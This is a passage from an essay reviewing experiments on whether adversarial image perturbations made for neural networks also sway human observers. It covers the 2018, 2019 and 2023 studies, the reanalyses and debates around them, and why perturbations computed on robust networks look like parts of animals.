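Later work supports the first half of this alternative and contradicts the second. Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations from robust versions of ResNet-50, which has no feedback connections, and these changed many people's answers without a mask. The supplement to their paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), describes a test with exposures of up to 800 milliseconds and an ℓ2 budget of 20. People made mistakes about as often at long exposures as at the original 200 milliseconds. Shorter exposures raised the error rate modestly or not at all.

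An exposure of 800 milliseconds leaves ample time for feedback, so feedback does not protect people against adversarial perturbations in general. The network's training made the difference, since a standard ResNet-50 with the same layers, and also without feedback, produced perturbations that barely affected people. The size of the perturbations does not explain the difference from 2018, because a budget of 32 levels allows an ℓ2 norm of about 49 on pictures of the same size.

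Feedback could still explain why people with more time resist perturbations from standard networks. But a longer look also lets the eyes move to a telling detail and the visual system gather more evidence about the object, even if signals travel in only one direction. This extra evidence alone could outweigh a weak perturbation.

The 2018 experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it used only two exposure times, 63 and 71 milliseconds, and always with a mask. A reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper had asked how people would do with more or less time. A better test of feedback would show the same adversarial images for the same short time with and without the mask, so that the eyes had equal time to move in both cases.

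## Whether people can guess the machine's label: the 2019 study and its reanalysis

In the 2018 experiment, people glimpsed each picture and said what it showed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead gave people unlimited time and asked them to guess what label a machine had given the picture. People guessed the machine's label more often than chance in all eight experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that most of the agreement between people and machines was weak. In their own experiments, agreement fell to chance or near chance when they changed the answer options or the pictures.

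### Eight guessing experiments

Participants were told that a machine had labeled pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and had to guess which label it had given each one. Each experiment had 200 new participants recruited online, except for one that had 400.

Half of the experiments used 48 "fooling" patterns, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had published in 2015. An evolutionary algorithm generates these patterns without starting from a photograph. It makes random changes to a pattern and keeps the ones that raise a network's confidence in some class. AlexNet classifies one arrangement of crossed red lines as a baseball. The 48 patterns have regular, repeating shapes. Zhou and Firestone also tested eight images from another version of the algorithm, which look something like coloured television static.

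The other pictures started as recognisable images. In 100 handwritten digits, the perturbation changed up to 14% of the pixels. In 22 photographs, it filled only a small patch in one corner. The last set showed 106 computer-rendered objects with altered surface textures, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill from several angles.

| Pictures and task | Chance | Mean agreement | People above chance | Pictures above chance |
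|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| Patterns: say what the picture is, from 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Static: find the picture that fits a label, from 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
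| Digits: guess the machine's label from 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

Mean agreement is the share of answers that matched the machine's label. Zhou and Firestone reported it only for the experiment in the top row, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated the rest from the published data. The last two columns count every person or picture with agreement above chance, even slightly.

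Zhou and Firestone worried that people might match pictures to labels by something superficial, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob because bagels are golden. They therefore asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". People still preferred the first choice, though less strongly, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate deeper features of these images. This doesn't quite follow, because the network was usually more than 99% confident in its first choice. Its second choice therefore usually received less than 1% confidence, and people may not have found that label tempting.

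### How weak agreement can look strong

A person who guesses at random among the 48 labels should match the machine on one of the 48 patterns. Zhou and Firestone counted as above chance everyone who matched on two or more patterns and half of those who matched on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people who did the two versions of the task matched the machine on even half of the patterns.

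Mean agreement can also mislead. Suppose 5 of the 48 patterns plainly depict their target, so everyone labels them as the machine did, and everyone guesses at random on the other 43. Each person then matches the machine on at least five patterns, so 100% of people are above chance. Mean agreement is about 12%, or six times the chance level, even though nobody understood anything about 43 of the patterns.

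The real data were less lopsided than this. In the example, only about half of the patterns would score above chance, most of them by luck, whereas 79% did in the experiment. But some patterns contributed far more than others, such as one that the network labeled a chain-link fence and that looks like one. When people guessed the machine's label, it was their most common answer for only a quarter of the patterns, and its average rank among their answers was ninth. But it was among their five most common answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance, so most patterns gave people some clue.

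*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post, applies a stricter test, counting only people and pictures that were significantly above chance. For the 3D objects, this lowers the share of people from 83% to 16% and the share of pictures from 78% to 44%. For the static, it lowers the share of people from 81% to 8%, but the 8% means little because each person gave only eight answers and had to get at least five right to count.

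The post also raises a problem specific to the static. All eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people could rule out the ones they had already chosen, and their accuracy rose from one trial to the next. Elimination cannot explain the whole effect, though, because even on the first trial people were right about a quarter of the time, which is twice the chance rate.

For the digits, the post finds that people answered "8" to a great many pictures and concludes that they did not really agree with the machine. This preference may explain why agreement was above chance on some pictures. But it would not raise the mean if each digit was the target equally often, because answering "8" every time would then be right on one picture in nine, the same as chance.

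### Changing the options and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with about 200 people each. In one, they showed people ten of the 48 patterns and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong labels came at random from the original set, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. When the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For instance, one pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. The other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, all of which can also contain such a curve. People can evidently use the curve to narrow down the possibilities, but not to single out "volcano".

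The choice of pattern matters just as much. The algorithm had produced five patterns for each class, and the network classified all of them with the same high confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then showed the chosen patterns to new participants. These participants agreed with the network far more often than chance on the patterns that looked most like their class (d = 2.01) and well below chance on those that looked least like it (d = 0.99 in the other direction). In the published reviews of the paper, Dujmović and colleagues mention that agreement on "tile roof" fell from 75% with one pattern to about 17% with another. Therefore, although most participants agreed with the network on one tile roof pattern, they and the network did not recognize tile roofs in the same way.

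For patterns made to fool a classifier of handwritten digits, people's agreement with the classifier was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten possible answers. Agreement was 13.5% for the regular patterns and 10.4% for the static, compared with about 26% for the patterns aimed at ImageNet networks. An earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), reports that agreement on individual patterns in one set of ten ImageNet patterns ranged from 5% to 59%.

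Dujmović and colleagues also made new static images by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident of a class. Participants saw three of these images beside photographs of the target class and chose the one that contained the target. They performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. This is the clearest negative result of the five experiments because it does not depend on hand-picked labels or images.

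The remaining experiment tested Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that visible perturbations tend to look like their target to people if they transfer well between networks. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random (d = 1.87), but slightly below chance when the alternatives shared features with the pattern. Agreement among networks therefore did not make the patterns easier for people to identify.

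### Firestone's defence

eLife published its reviews of the paper with the replies by Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone, one of the reviewers, signed his comments. He mainly objected that the critics had misstated what he and Zhou were trying to refute. Nguyen and colleagues had described their patterns as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Firestone compared this to a claim that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, even if most lose very little. By the same reasoning, he argued, counting how many people beat chance is a fair way to show that the patterns are not totally unrecognisable. He added that a baseline of 45% made the reported 88% more impressive, since readers would have assumed a baseline of 50%.

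Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be produced, which is still true. They added that Zhou and Firestone had gone beyond the modest conclusion, for instance by writing of "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine.

Firestone is right that the data show people can make some sense of the patterns. Even the critics' preferred measure is above chance in all eight experiments. But the number of people who beat chance does not show how much people and machines agree, just as the share of dieters who lost weight does not show how much they lost.

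Firestone also objected to the hand-picked labels because the researchers, who have human vision themselves, could choose the labels that looked most tempting and then find that other people were tempted too. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that this was a danger, and said they did not claim that agreement would be near chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. Agreement depends on the options as well as the picture, so neither experiment measures how well people read the patterns in general. The hand-picked labels may make 28.5% too low as an estimate of overall agreement, and the original experiment's 74% may be too high because a random label is often easy to reject.

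He accepted that people could not interpret the new static images, but suggested that the eye may not be able to resolve the relevant detail. If so, the failure would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues doubted that limited acuity was the main reason for such failures, since networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colour or pose, and people can easily see those changes.

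### Knowledge that free naming misses

Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, argued more generally for forced choices, because people often know more than they can report. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex cannot describe a line in front of them but can answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical. A comparison that relies on free description may therefore underestimate what people perceive.

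Lepori and Firestone asked participants to transcribe adversarial speech, synthetic clips that a speech recogniser transcribes correctly but that sound like noise to people. Participants got 0.6% of the clips right after one hearing, and none when they could replay them. They transcribed ordinary computer speech correctly at least 97% of the time.

Five forced-choice experiments, each with 100 recruits and a chance level of 50%, gave a different picture:

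| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Tell a clip from the same clip played backward | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

People could tell forward clips from backward ones without understanding any words, since reversed sound differs from natural sound in other ways. The missing-word test is better evidence of understanding, because someone who hears "It is no use crying over spilled" has to catch at least one word to prefer "milk" to "medicine". In the experiment that hid the options, people who heard the clip only once were right 69.8% of the time, so they had not used the options to work out what to listen for.

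The sums are harder still, because one misheard word usually leads to the wrong answer. Hearing only "minus" might help a little, since it makes a small answer more likely. But people were right 67.8% of the time even when that strategy would have led them to the wrong option. Lepori and Firestone took this as a sign of nearly complete comprehension. On average, though, people would score 64.6% if they understood 29% of the sums and guessed the rest.

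These experiments show convincingly that people who cannot name something may still perceive it. They also imply that a difference between people and machines is more credible when it persists in a forced-choice test, as it did with the new static that Dujmović and colleagues made. But the speech clips differ from adversarial images in an important way. They contain no other message that competes with the one the machine recognizes, so people can understand them without mishearing anything.

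### More errors on altered digits

In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues asked people to name altered handwritten digits, with no time limit and no list of options. Each of their two experiments had 300 participants. When the alterations were designed to make a neural network see a particular wrong digit, people named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of unaltered ones. When the alterations were designed to make it see any wrong digit, people named 82.7% correctly, compared with 97.8% of unaltered ones.

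The second drop is large for people who had unlimited time, but the perturbations were also very large. The untargeted method changed each digit's 784 pixels by an average of about 96 levels out of 255, roughly five times as much as the targeted method. Harding and colleagues suggested that the amount of change might explain the difference between the two methods. They did not test random noise or a flipped perturbation of the same size, either of which might have caused as many errors.

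As with the extra errors in 2018, lower accuracy alone does not show that people's answers shifted toward the network's. Suppose people misread 17 of 100 altered digits, and the network labels all 100 as some other digit. If the perturbation only makes the digits harder to read, and people's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, about two of the 17 will match the network's answer by chance. Showing such a shift would take clearly more than two matches, as well as a comparison with other perturbations, because people confuse some digits anyway. Harding and colleagues reported only how often people were right.

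In another of their tasks, people saw two images and said whether they showed the same digit. With the untargeted method, they wrongly answered "same" on 5.2% of the pairs that combined an altered digit with a clean example of the digit the network had reported. They also wrongly answered "different" on 5.0% of the pairs that combined an altered digit with its own original. The first kind of error might reflect a pull toward the network's answer, but general difficulty in reading the digits would explain both.

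### Guessing a label and being swayed

To guess a machine's label, a person only needs to find something in the picture that suggests it. In the photographs with an altered corner, the patch sometimes looks like a small version of the target. Someone looking at a daisy can notice a jaguar-like smudge in the corner and answer "jaguar", even though the daisy looks the same as before. Zhou and Firestone themselves noted that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. With the digits, participants could not give the obvious answer, the original digit, because Zhou and Firestone had left it off the list.

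A perturbation influences a person if it changes their answer about what the picture shows. Zhou and Firestone could not test for this because they showed only the adversarial version of each picture. With the fooling patterns, asking "What is this?" instead of asking for the machine's label made almost no difference, but these patterns, unlike a photograph of a daisy, depict nothing that people could name instead.

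Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. They may be right, but a perturbation that people cannot spot might still influence a few of their answers.

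## The 2023 experiments with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked, but changed the question. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Nearly 1,200 people took part in three experiments. In each, they agreed with the networks slightly more often than chance, even when the perturbation changed no pixel value by more than 2 levels out of 255. It is less clear whether the pictures they chose really looked more like cats to them.

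### Cancelling out the object

In a photograph of an omelette altered toward "cat", the omelette is the dominant signal and the perturbation is a faint one. Veerabadran and colleagues assumed that people would still call the picture an omelette. They asked whether the perturbation carries some statistical regularity of natural images that people, like neural networks, are sensitive to.

Suppose an observer compares two versions of the omelette by estimating how cat-like each one is, with some random error, and the perturbation raises one estimate by a fifth of the error's standard deviation. The omelette itself affects both estimates equally, so its effect cancels out. The observer then picks the altered picture with probability Φ(0.2 / √2), or about 56%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and √2 appears because the comparison contains two errors. Asking people to name a clear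 photograph would not reveal an effect this small. By the same formula, a choice rate of 52% corresponds to a shift of only 0.07 standard deviations.

Psychologists have used forced comparisons to pick up unnoticed differences since the nineteenth century. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885), Peirce and Jastrow each felt the pressure on a fingertip rise and then fall slightly, or fall and then rise, and had to say which. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 3, with 0 meaning that it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all". On these zero-confidence trials, Peirce was right 62% of the time and Jastrow 70%. When the changes were a third as large, Jastrow was still right on 67% of his zero-confidence trials. They concluded that no difference is too small to influence such comparisons, given enough trials.

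### The task

Participants in the 2023 experiments worked online, on their own computers. The two pictures stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key for left or right. Both pictures had the same limit on how far their pixel values could differ from the original photograph, either 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, so they could differ from each other by up to twice that limit.

Each person answered 104 questions. Eight of these were catch trials with an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered dog or an unaltered cat looks more cat-like. In the first two experiments, a single mistake on a catch trial ended the session and excluded the person's data. The third experiment allowed one mistake. Someone pressing keys at random would pass about once in 256 attempts with no mistakes allowed, and about once in 28 with one allowed.

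The paper numbers these experiments 2 to 4 because Experiment 1 is the 2018 study with brief exposures. Experiments 2 to 4 differ in what the second picture contains.

### More or less of the true class

In Experiment 2, the photograph actually showed the target. One version of a cat photograph had a perturbation that made the networks more confident of "cat", and the other had one that made them less confident. Participants said which version looked more like a cat. The advantage of this design is that the question makes sense, since some photographs of cats show a cat more clearly than others.

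The weakness of this result is that people could agree with the networks just by choosing the clearer picture. A perturbation that strengthens the outline of a cat's ears may raise the networks' score for "cat", and one that smudges the outline may lower it. People would probably choose the crisper cat too. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledged that sharpening and blurring might explain the result. If so, the perturbation would not contain anything that could make another object look like a cat.

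### The same perturbation, mirrored

In Experiment 3, the target was something the photograph did not show. One version of the photograph carried a perturbation toward that target, and the other carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right. Sharpening is a less likely explanation here, because sharpening a photograph of an omelette, for example, would not make it look more like a cat.

Mirroring the perturbation from left to right is a stricter control than the researchers' 2018 control, which turned it upside down. The left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do, so a mirrored perturbation is more likely to land on similar content.

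The comparison also bears on whether a perturbation has to fit the picture underneath, which the 2018 experiment left open. If the perturbation contained a bit of cat that was recognisable on any background, its mirror image should work equally well, since a cat facing left is as much a cat as one facing right. People preferred the unmirrored version, so at least part of the effect seems to depend on how the perturbation and the photograph combine.

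A perturbation that fits the picture may also be easier to see. Someone who has no idea which omelette is more cat-like might choose the one that looks tampered with. Veerabadran and colleagues found in a control experiment that the unmirrored versions looked more distorted to people, but they reported that perceived distortion did not account for the choices in Experiment 3.

### One pair of pictures, two questions

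Experiment 4 dealt with distortion more directly. Both versions of the photograph were perturbed toward something absent from it, one toward "cat", for example, and the other toward "truck". In alternating blocks of trials, participants chose the version that looked more like a cat or the one that looked more like a truck.

A fixed preference for one of the pictures cannot produce an effect in this design. If people choose the less grainy version 60% of the time whatever the question, they follow the perturbation on 60% of trials under one question and 40% under the other, which averages to the 50% expected by chance. The effect arose because participants responded differently to the same two pictures depending on what they were looking for.

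The drawback is that participants had to answer a very strange question. They may have interpreted "more cat-like" in various ways when neither omelette looked anything like a cat. That would add noise and probably weaken the effect, but it would not by itself push the answers toward the image the networks rated more cat-like. The strangeness matters more for interpreting the answers, because people with no sensible basis for choosing may look for any basis at all.

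The choice of classes also limits the conclusion, because each of the four pairs set an animal against a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. People might have chosen the version with softer, more irregular texture when asked about the animal, and the one with harder, straighter edges when asked about the object. That would count as following the perturbation, but it would not show sensitivity to cats as distinct from sheep. The 2018 experiment with altered airplane images tested a finer distinction, between cats and dogs, but with much larger perturbations and brief exposures.

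### A few extra answers in a hundred

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Bias above 50% (95% interval) | Cohen's d at 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | More and less of the true class | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | Toward a target, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
| 4 | Toward one target and toward another | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

These intervals describe the average bias over all four budgets. Each person answered 96 questions, not counting catch trials, and would have agreed with the networks on about 48 by guessing. The average participant agreed on about 52 in Experiment 2 and about 54 in the other two experiments.

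The bias grew with the budget in all three experiments. Most surprisingly, it was statistically reliable even at the smallest budget, 2 levels. In Experiment 4, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at that budget. If the 96 questions were divided equally among the budgets, each person answered 24 at 2 levels and followed the perturbation on about half a question more than the 12 expected from guessing. A difference this small was detectable only because there were many participants. The average over all budgets was about 6 points above chance, so the three larger budgets must have averaged roughly 7.

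The size of the bias varied by class. In Experiments 3 and 4, the bias also rose more steeply with the budget for some classes than for others, but the evidence for this was weaker in Experiment 2 (p = 0.067). The bias was reliably above chance for every class or pair of classes in every experiment, so the overall effect did not come from a single easy target.

In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, showed an audience two versions of a picture, one altered toward "cat" and one toward "truck" by at most 2 levels, and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50% more people raised their hands for the "cat" version than for the "truck" version, which would be a split of 60 to 40, much stronger than the 52% in the experiment. The experimental average is the better guide, because the demonstration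 used a single pair of pictures and audience members could see one another's hands.

### The gap between people and networks

In Experiment 4, at 2 levels, responses followed the perturbation on 85.3% of trials for a network outside the ensemble and 52% for people. The network's bias above the 50% expected by chance was therefore nearly 18 times as large as people's.

A participant who presses a key without looking will follow the perturbation half the time, so inattention accounts for some of this gap, but it can't account for much. If attentive people were as sensitive as the network, an overall rate of 52% would mean that participants looked properly at only about 6% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. Hardly anyone that inattentive would have passed the catch trials. Veerabadran and colleagues also considered inattention a minor factor.

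Veerabadran and colleagues attribute most of the gap in susceptibility to differences between networks and human vision. Networks learn from poorer data than people do, and many are trained only to classify. They represent depth and separate objects only implicitly, if at all, and most lack feedback connections. For each difference, the researchers cite work in which making networks slightly more like human vision in that respect made them harder to fool. That evidence comes from networks, so it doesn't show how much each difference contributes to people's resistance.

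### Checks against simpler explanations

If people and networks respond to the same thing in the images, the images that affect networks most should also affect people most. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the human bias for each image with the bias of a network outside the ensemble and found weak but highly significant rank correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4.

These data could hardly have produced stronger correlations, because each analysis covered 1,536 images, with only about 24 answers per image. Even if an image had no effect, chance would give it an apparent bias of at least 12 percentage points in either direction about 31% of the time. But the correlations may arise partly because larger budgets affect both people and networks more, so they are only modest evidence that people and networks agree on individual images.

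A small average bias might also come from a few pictures with a large effect. If everyone followed the perturbation on 4% of the pictures and guessed on the rest, the overall rate would be 52%. The bias would then be much larger on those pictures than on the others, so Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether the bias in Experiment 4 was normally distributed across pictures. In almost all conditions, they found no credible evidence that it wasn't. The test would probably have detected a few pictures on which everyone followed the perturbation, but with so few answers per picture it could easily have missed a milder imbalance.

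They also checked whether conspicuous perturbations, such as texture on a plain sky, were responsible for the effect. They found no credible evidence that people were more sensitive to these, but they measured conspicuousness with a form of structural similarity, which Sen and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to what people notice. The check therefore does not rule out this explanation.

When Veerabadran and colleagues shuffled the data, all the effects disappeared. The results are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance or a quirk of the analysis, but this test does not show what participants were responding to.

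People made relatively few errors when they classified single altered images, even at 16 levels, so the perturbations had not turned the photographs into pictures of something else. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still wrote that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. That fairly describes how people name these pictures, and it is compatible with a small bias when people compare them side by side.

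### Changed perception or a faint cue

Veerabadran and colleagues and Sohl-Dickstein describe the effect as a bias in human perception. On this reading, the omelette altered toward "cat" looks very slightly more like a cat. A more modest reading is that both pictures just look like omelettes, but participants have to choose one, so they go by some faint difference, such as a patch that looks a little more like fur. Dujmović and colleagues had similarly explained much of the agreement in the 2019 study as educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

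Psychologists know this problem from other experiments. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl examined claims that beliefs, desires and actions change what people see. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it farther away than people who had thrown a light one. Other researchers repeated the experiment with more precise instructions. They found the effect when they asked people to take nonvisual factors into account, but not when they asked how far away the target looked. Throwing the ball had changed what people concluded about the distance rather than how it looked.

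The 2023 effect differs in that its cause is in the picture itself, so the viewer's visual system must register it somehow. But how a picture looks to people can still differ from what they conclude about it. To separate the two, an experiment could ask one group which picture looks more like a cat and another group which picture a machine would be more likely to call a cat. If the bias appeared mainly in the second group, that would support the faint-cue reading.

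The instructions may have mixed these two questions. Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but also told them that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Firestone and Scholl warn that people may adjust their answers to what they think an experiment is about. For example, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, but not when the experimenters had given them a convincing false reason for wearing it. Knowing about the machine could have encouraged participants to look for clues or guess its answer. But they could not have known from this which picture to choose, so something in the pictures must still have helped them choose the right one.

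Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Elsayed and Mozer suggest that some brain activity registers "a hint of cat" too weak for people to be confident or aware of it.

At 2 levels, participants plausibly noticed nothing most of the time. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people single photographs of birds and asked whether each had been altered. People did poorly at 1 and 2 levels, but they recognised most of the altered photographs at 4 levels and more than 80% at 8. So in the upper half of the range that Veerabadran and colleagues used, participants could probably often see that the pictures had been altered.

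Even at 2 levels, people who feel they are guessing on most trials may still notice something on a few. Someone who spots a useful difference in 4% of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest will follow the perturbation 52% of the time, and could truthfully report that the choices felt arbitrary. Noticing a difference in 4% of pairs seems plausible when people have unlimited time to look back and forth between two pictures.

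There is another reason not to read too much into what participants said. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* (Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris, 2013) reports an experiment that used magnetic pulses to the back of the head to suppress people's awareness of a briefly shown stimulus. People who said they had seen nothing could still do better than chance at a forced choice about it. This looks like unconscious vision, but a person who answers "no" may have had an impression and judged it too weak to count. Using a measure that does not depend on how readily someone says "yes", Lloyd and colleagues found no difference in sensitivity between the yes-or-no question and the forced choice.

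Researchers have since tried to get around this problem by having people compare their own decisions. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* describes a method in which observers make two perceptual judgements and then say which is more likely to be correct. The order is random, so a habit of favouring the first or second judgement does not distort the result. According to *New methods, old questions*, a study using this method found that people were aware of the stimuli whenever they could tell them apart better than chance. Critics object that people can be aware of something about a stimulus without being aware of the feature that matters for the task. This objection fits the altered omelette images fairly well, since someone might see that one version is grainier without seeing anything cat-like in the grain.

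In *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can detect a small misalignment they do not consciously see, again using a method designed to avoid response bias. They found some signs of perception without awareness but no conclusive evidence. If the question is still open for such simple stimuli, a general report that choices felt arbitrary cannot settle it for photographs.

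The faint-cue reading requires fewer assumptions, and nothing in Experiments 2 to 4 contradicts it. It still requires people to associate the cue with the right class, or at least the right kind of thing, even though the cue came from a perturbation that most people would take for noise. Without that association, the cue could not produce agreement with the networks.

Confidence ratings like those Peirce and Jastrow collected would narrow down the explanations for the bias. If the whole bias came from a few trials on which participants felt fairly sure, they had probably noticed something. If it persisted on trials where they saw no reason to prefer either picture, occasionally noticing something could not explain it. Even then, a faint cue might have influenced their choice without making the omelette look any more like a cat.

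## Perturbations from robust networks that change what people report

In the 2023 experiments at Google, perturbations shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues obtained a much larger effect that year by computing perturbations on robust networks. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, untargeted perturbations made people choose something other than the animal in the original photograph about 90% of the time. Targeted perturbations made them choose the animal the researchers intended 60% of the time. Participants saw each picture without a mask and had unlimited time to answer. However, the changes are so large that it is debatable whether they fool people or simply turn a picture of a dog into one of a frog.

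### Nine animals and no mask

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200. Participants chose among nine buttons labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The positions of the buttons changed randomly between trials.

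In the main experiments, the options always included the original animal, so someone who answered "frog" to an altered dog had chosen it over "dog". The most informative of the Google experiments did not offer the correct answer as an option.

Some trials showed a blue circle or triangle instead of an animal, and the researchers used mistakes on these to estimate how often each person answered without paying attention. If that happens on a share γ of trials, and the person then picks one of the nine buttons at random, the corrected rate for any answer is

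p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ),

where p̂ is the observed rate. The average γ was 4.9%, at which an observed rate of 57.6% becomes 60%. The correction therefore makes little difference to the results.

Gaziv and colleagues computed the perturbations using four versions of ResNet-50 with the same layers. One had standard training, and the other three were trained adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, they computed one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one toward each of the other animals.

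### The gradient step with an ℓ2 budget

The method, projected gradient descent, repeats this step:

δ ← Proj_ε(δ + η∇L(f(x + δ), y)).

Here x is the photograph, δ the perturbation so far, f the network, y the correct class and η the step size. The loss L is high when the network gives y a low probability, so following its gradient ∇L makes the correct class less likely. For a targeted perturbation, y is the target class and the plus sign becomes a minus, which makes the target more likely. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget ε, Proj_ε scales the perturbation down until the norm equals ε; otherwise it leaves the perturbation unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues took between 200 and 2,000 steps, depending on the budget.

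This step changes each value in proportion to its influence on the score, unlike the sign step in the Google experiments. In the earlier example with four pixel values, the sign step changed each by 2 levels and raised the score by 0.22. A proportional step with the same ℓ2 norm changes the four values by about 1.9, −3.2, 0.6 and −1.3 levels and raises the score by 0.25.

The ℓ2 budget also allows larger changes if the perturbation is confined to part of the picture. If it covers only a quarter of the picture, a norm of 30 allows changes of about 39 levels per value, which is enough to paint an eye or darken an outline.

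### Why the changes look like parts of an animal

Changing a picture to raise a standard network's score for "frog" usually just makes the picture grainier. With a robust network, the same procedure produces something that looks like a frog. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that this also happens with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of the picture. The effect is therefore not specific to adversarial training.

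Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offered an explanation based on a simple model. In the model, a picture has one strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each shifted toward the right class by 0.03 standard deviations. A single weak feature is right about 51% of the time, but the average of all of them is right 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

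An attacker can reverse that average by shifting every weak feature by 0.06, a change too small to matter in any one of them. The same shift barely affects the strong feature. A classifier trained to withstand such attacks has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. An attacker must then change the strong feature to change the classifier's answer. In a photograph, that feature might be the shape of a muzzle or the edge of a wing.

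Real networks fit this description fairly well. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other parts of the image that people would consider relevant. When they used the gradients of robust networks to change images well beyond the perturbation limit used in training, the images often looked like members of another class. They judged this by eye, whereas Gaziv and colleagues measured it with participants who did not know the target class.

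*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more geometric explanation. Most possible changes to a photograph produce something that no camera would record, and only a few directions lead to another plausible photograph. Robust training discourages a network from responding to changes in any direction, but the network must still respond to some of the plausible changes to tell dogs from frogs. It loses much less accuracy if it stops responding to implausible changes, so its gradient ends up pointing mostly toward plausible ones, such as adding a frog's eye. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small changes, being insensitive to implausible changes and having a gradient that points toward plausible ones go together, but their evidence that robust training produces these properties is experimental.

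### What people reported

People misclassified 11.6% of the unaltered photographs. Untargeted perturbations with a pixel budget of 30, made using the network trained at a budget of 3, raised the share of answers that differed from the original class to about 90%. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had only a weak effect.

People could have been wrong 90% of the time without seeing a different animal. If the perturbation had made the picture unrecognisable and everyone had guessed among the nine buttons, 89% of the answers would have been wrong.

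The targeted perturbations rule out guessing as the main explanation. At the same budget, people chose the target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. People who recognise a dog rarely call it a frog, so even 11% is higher than the rate we would expect without a perturbation. If their mistakes on unaltered photographs were spread evenly over the eight wrong answers, they would choose any particular one about 1.5% of the time.

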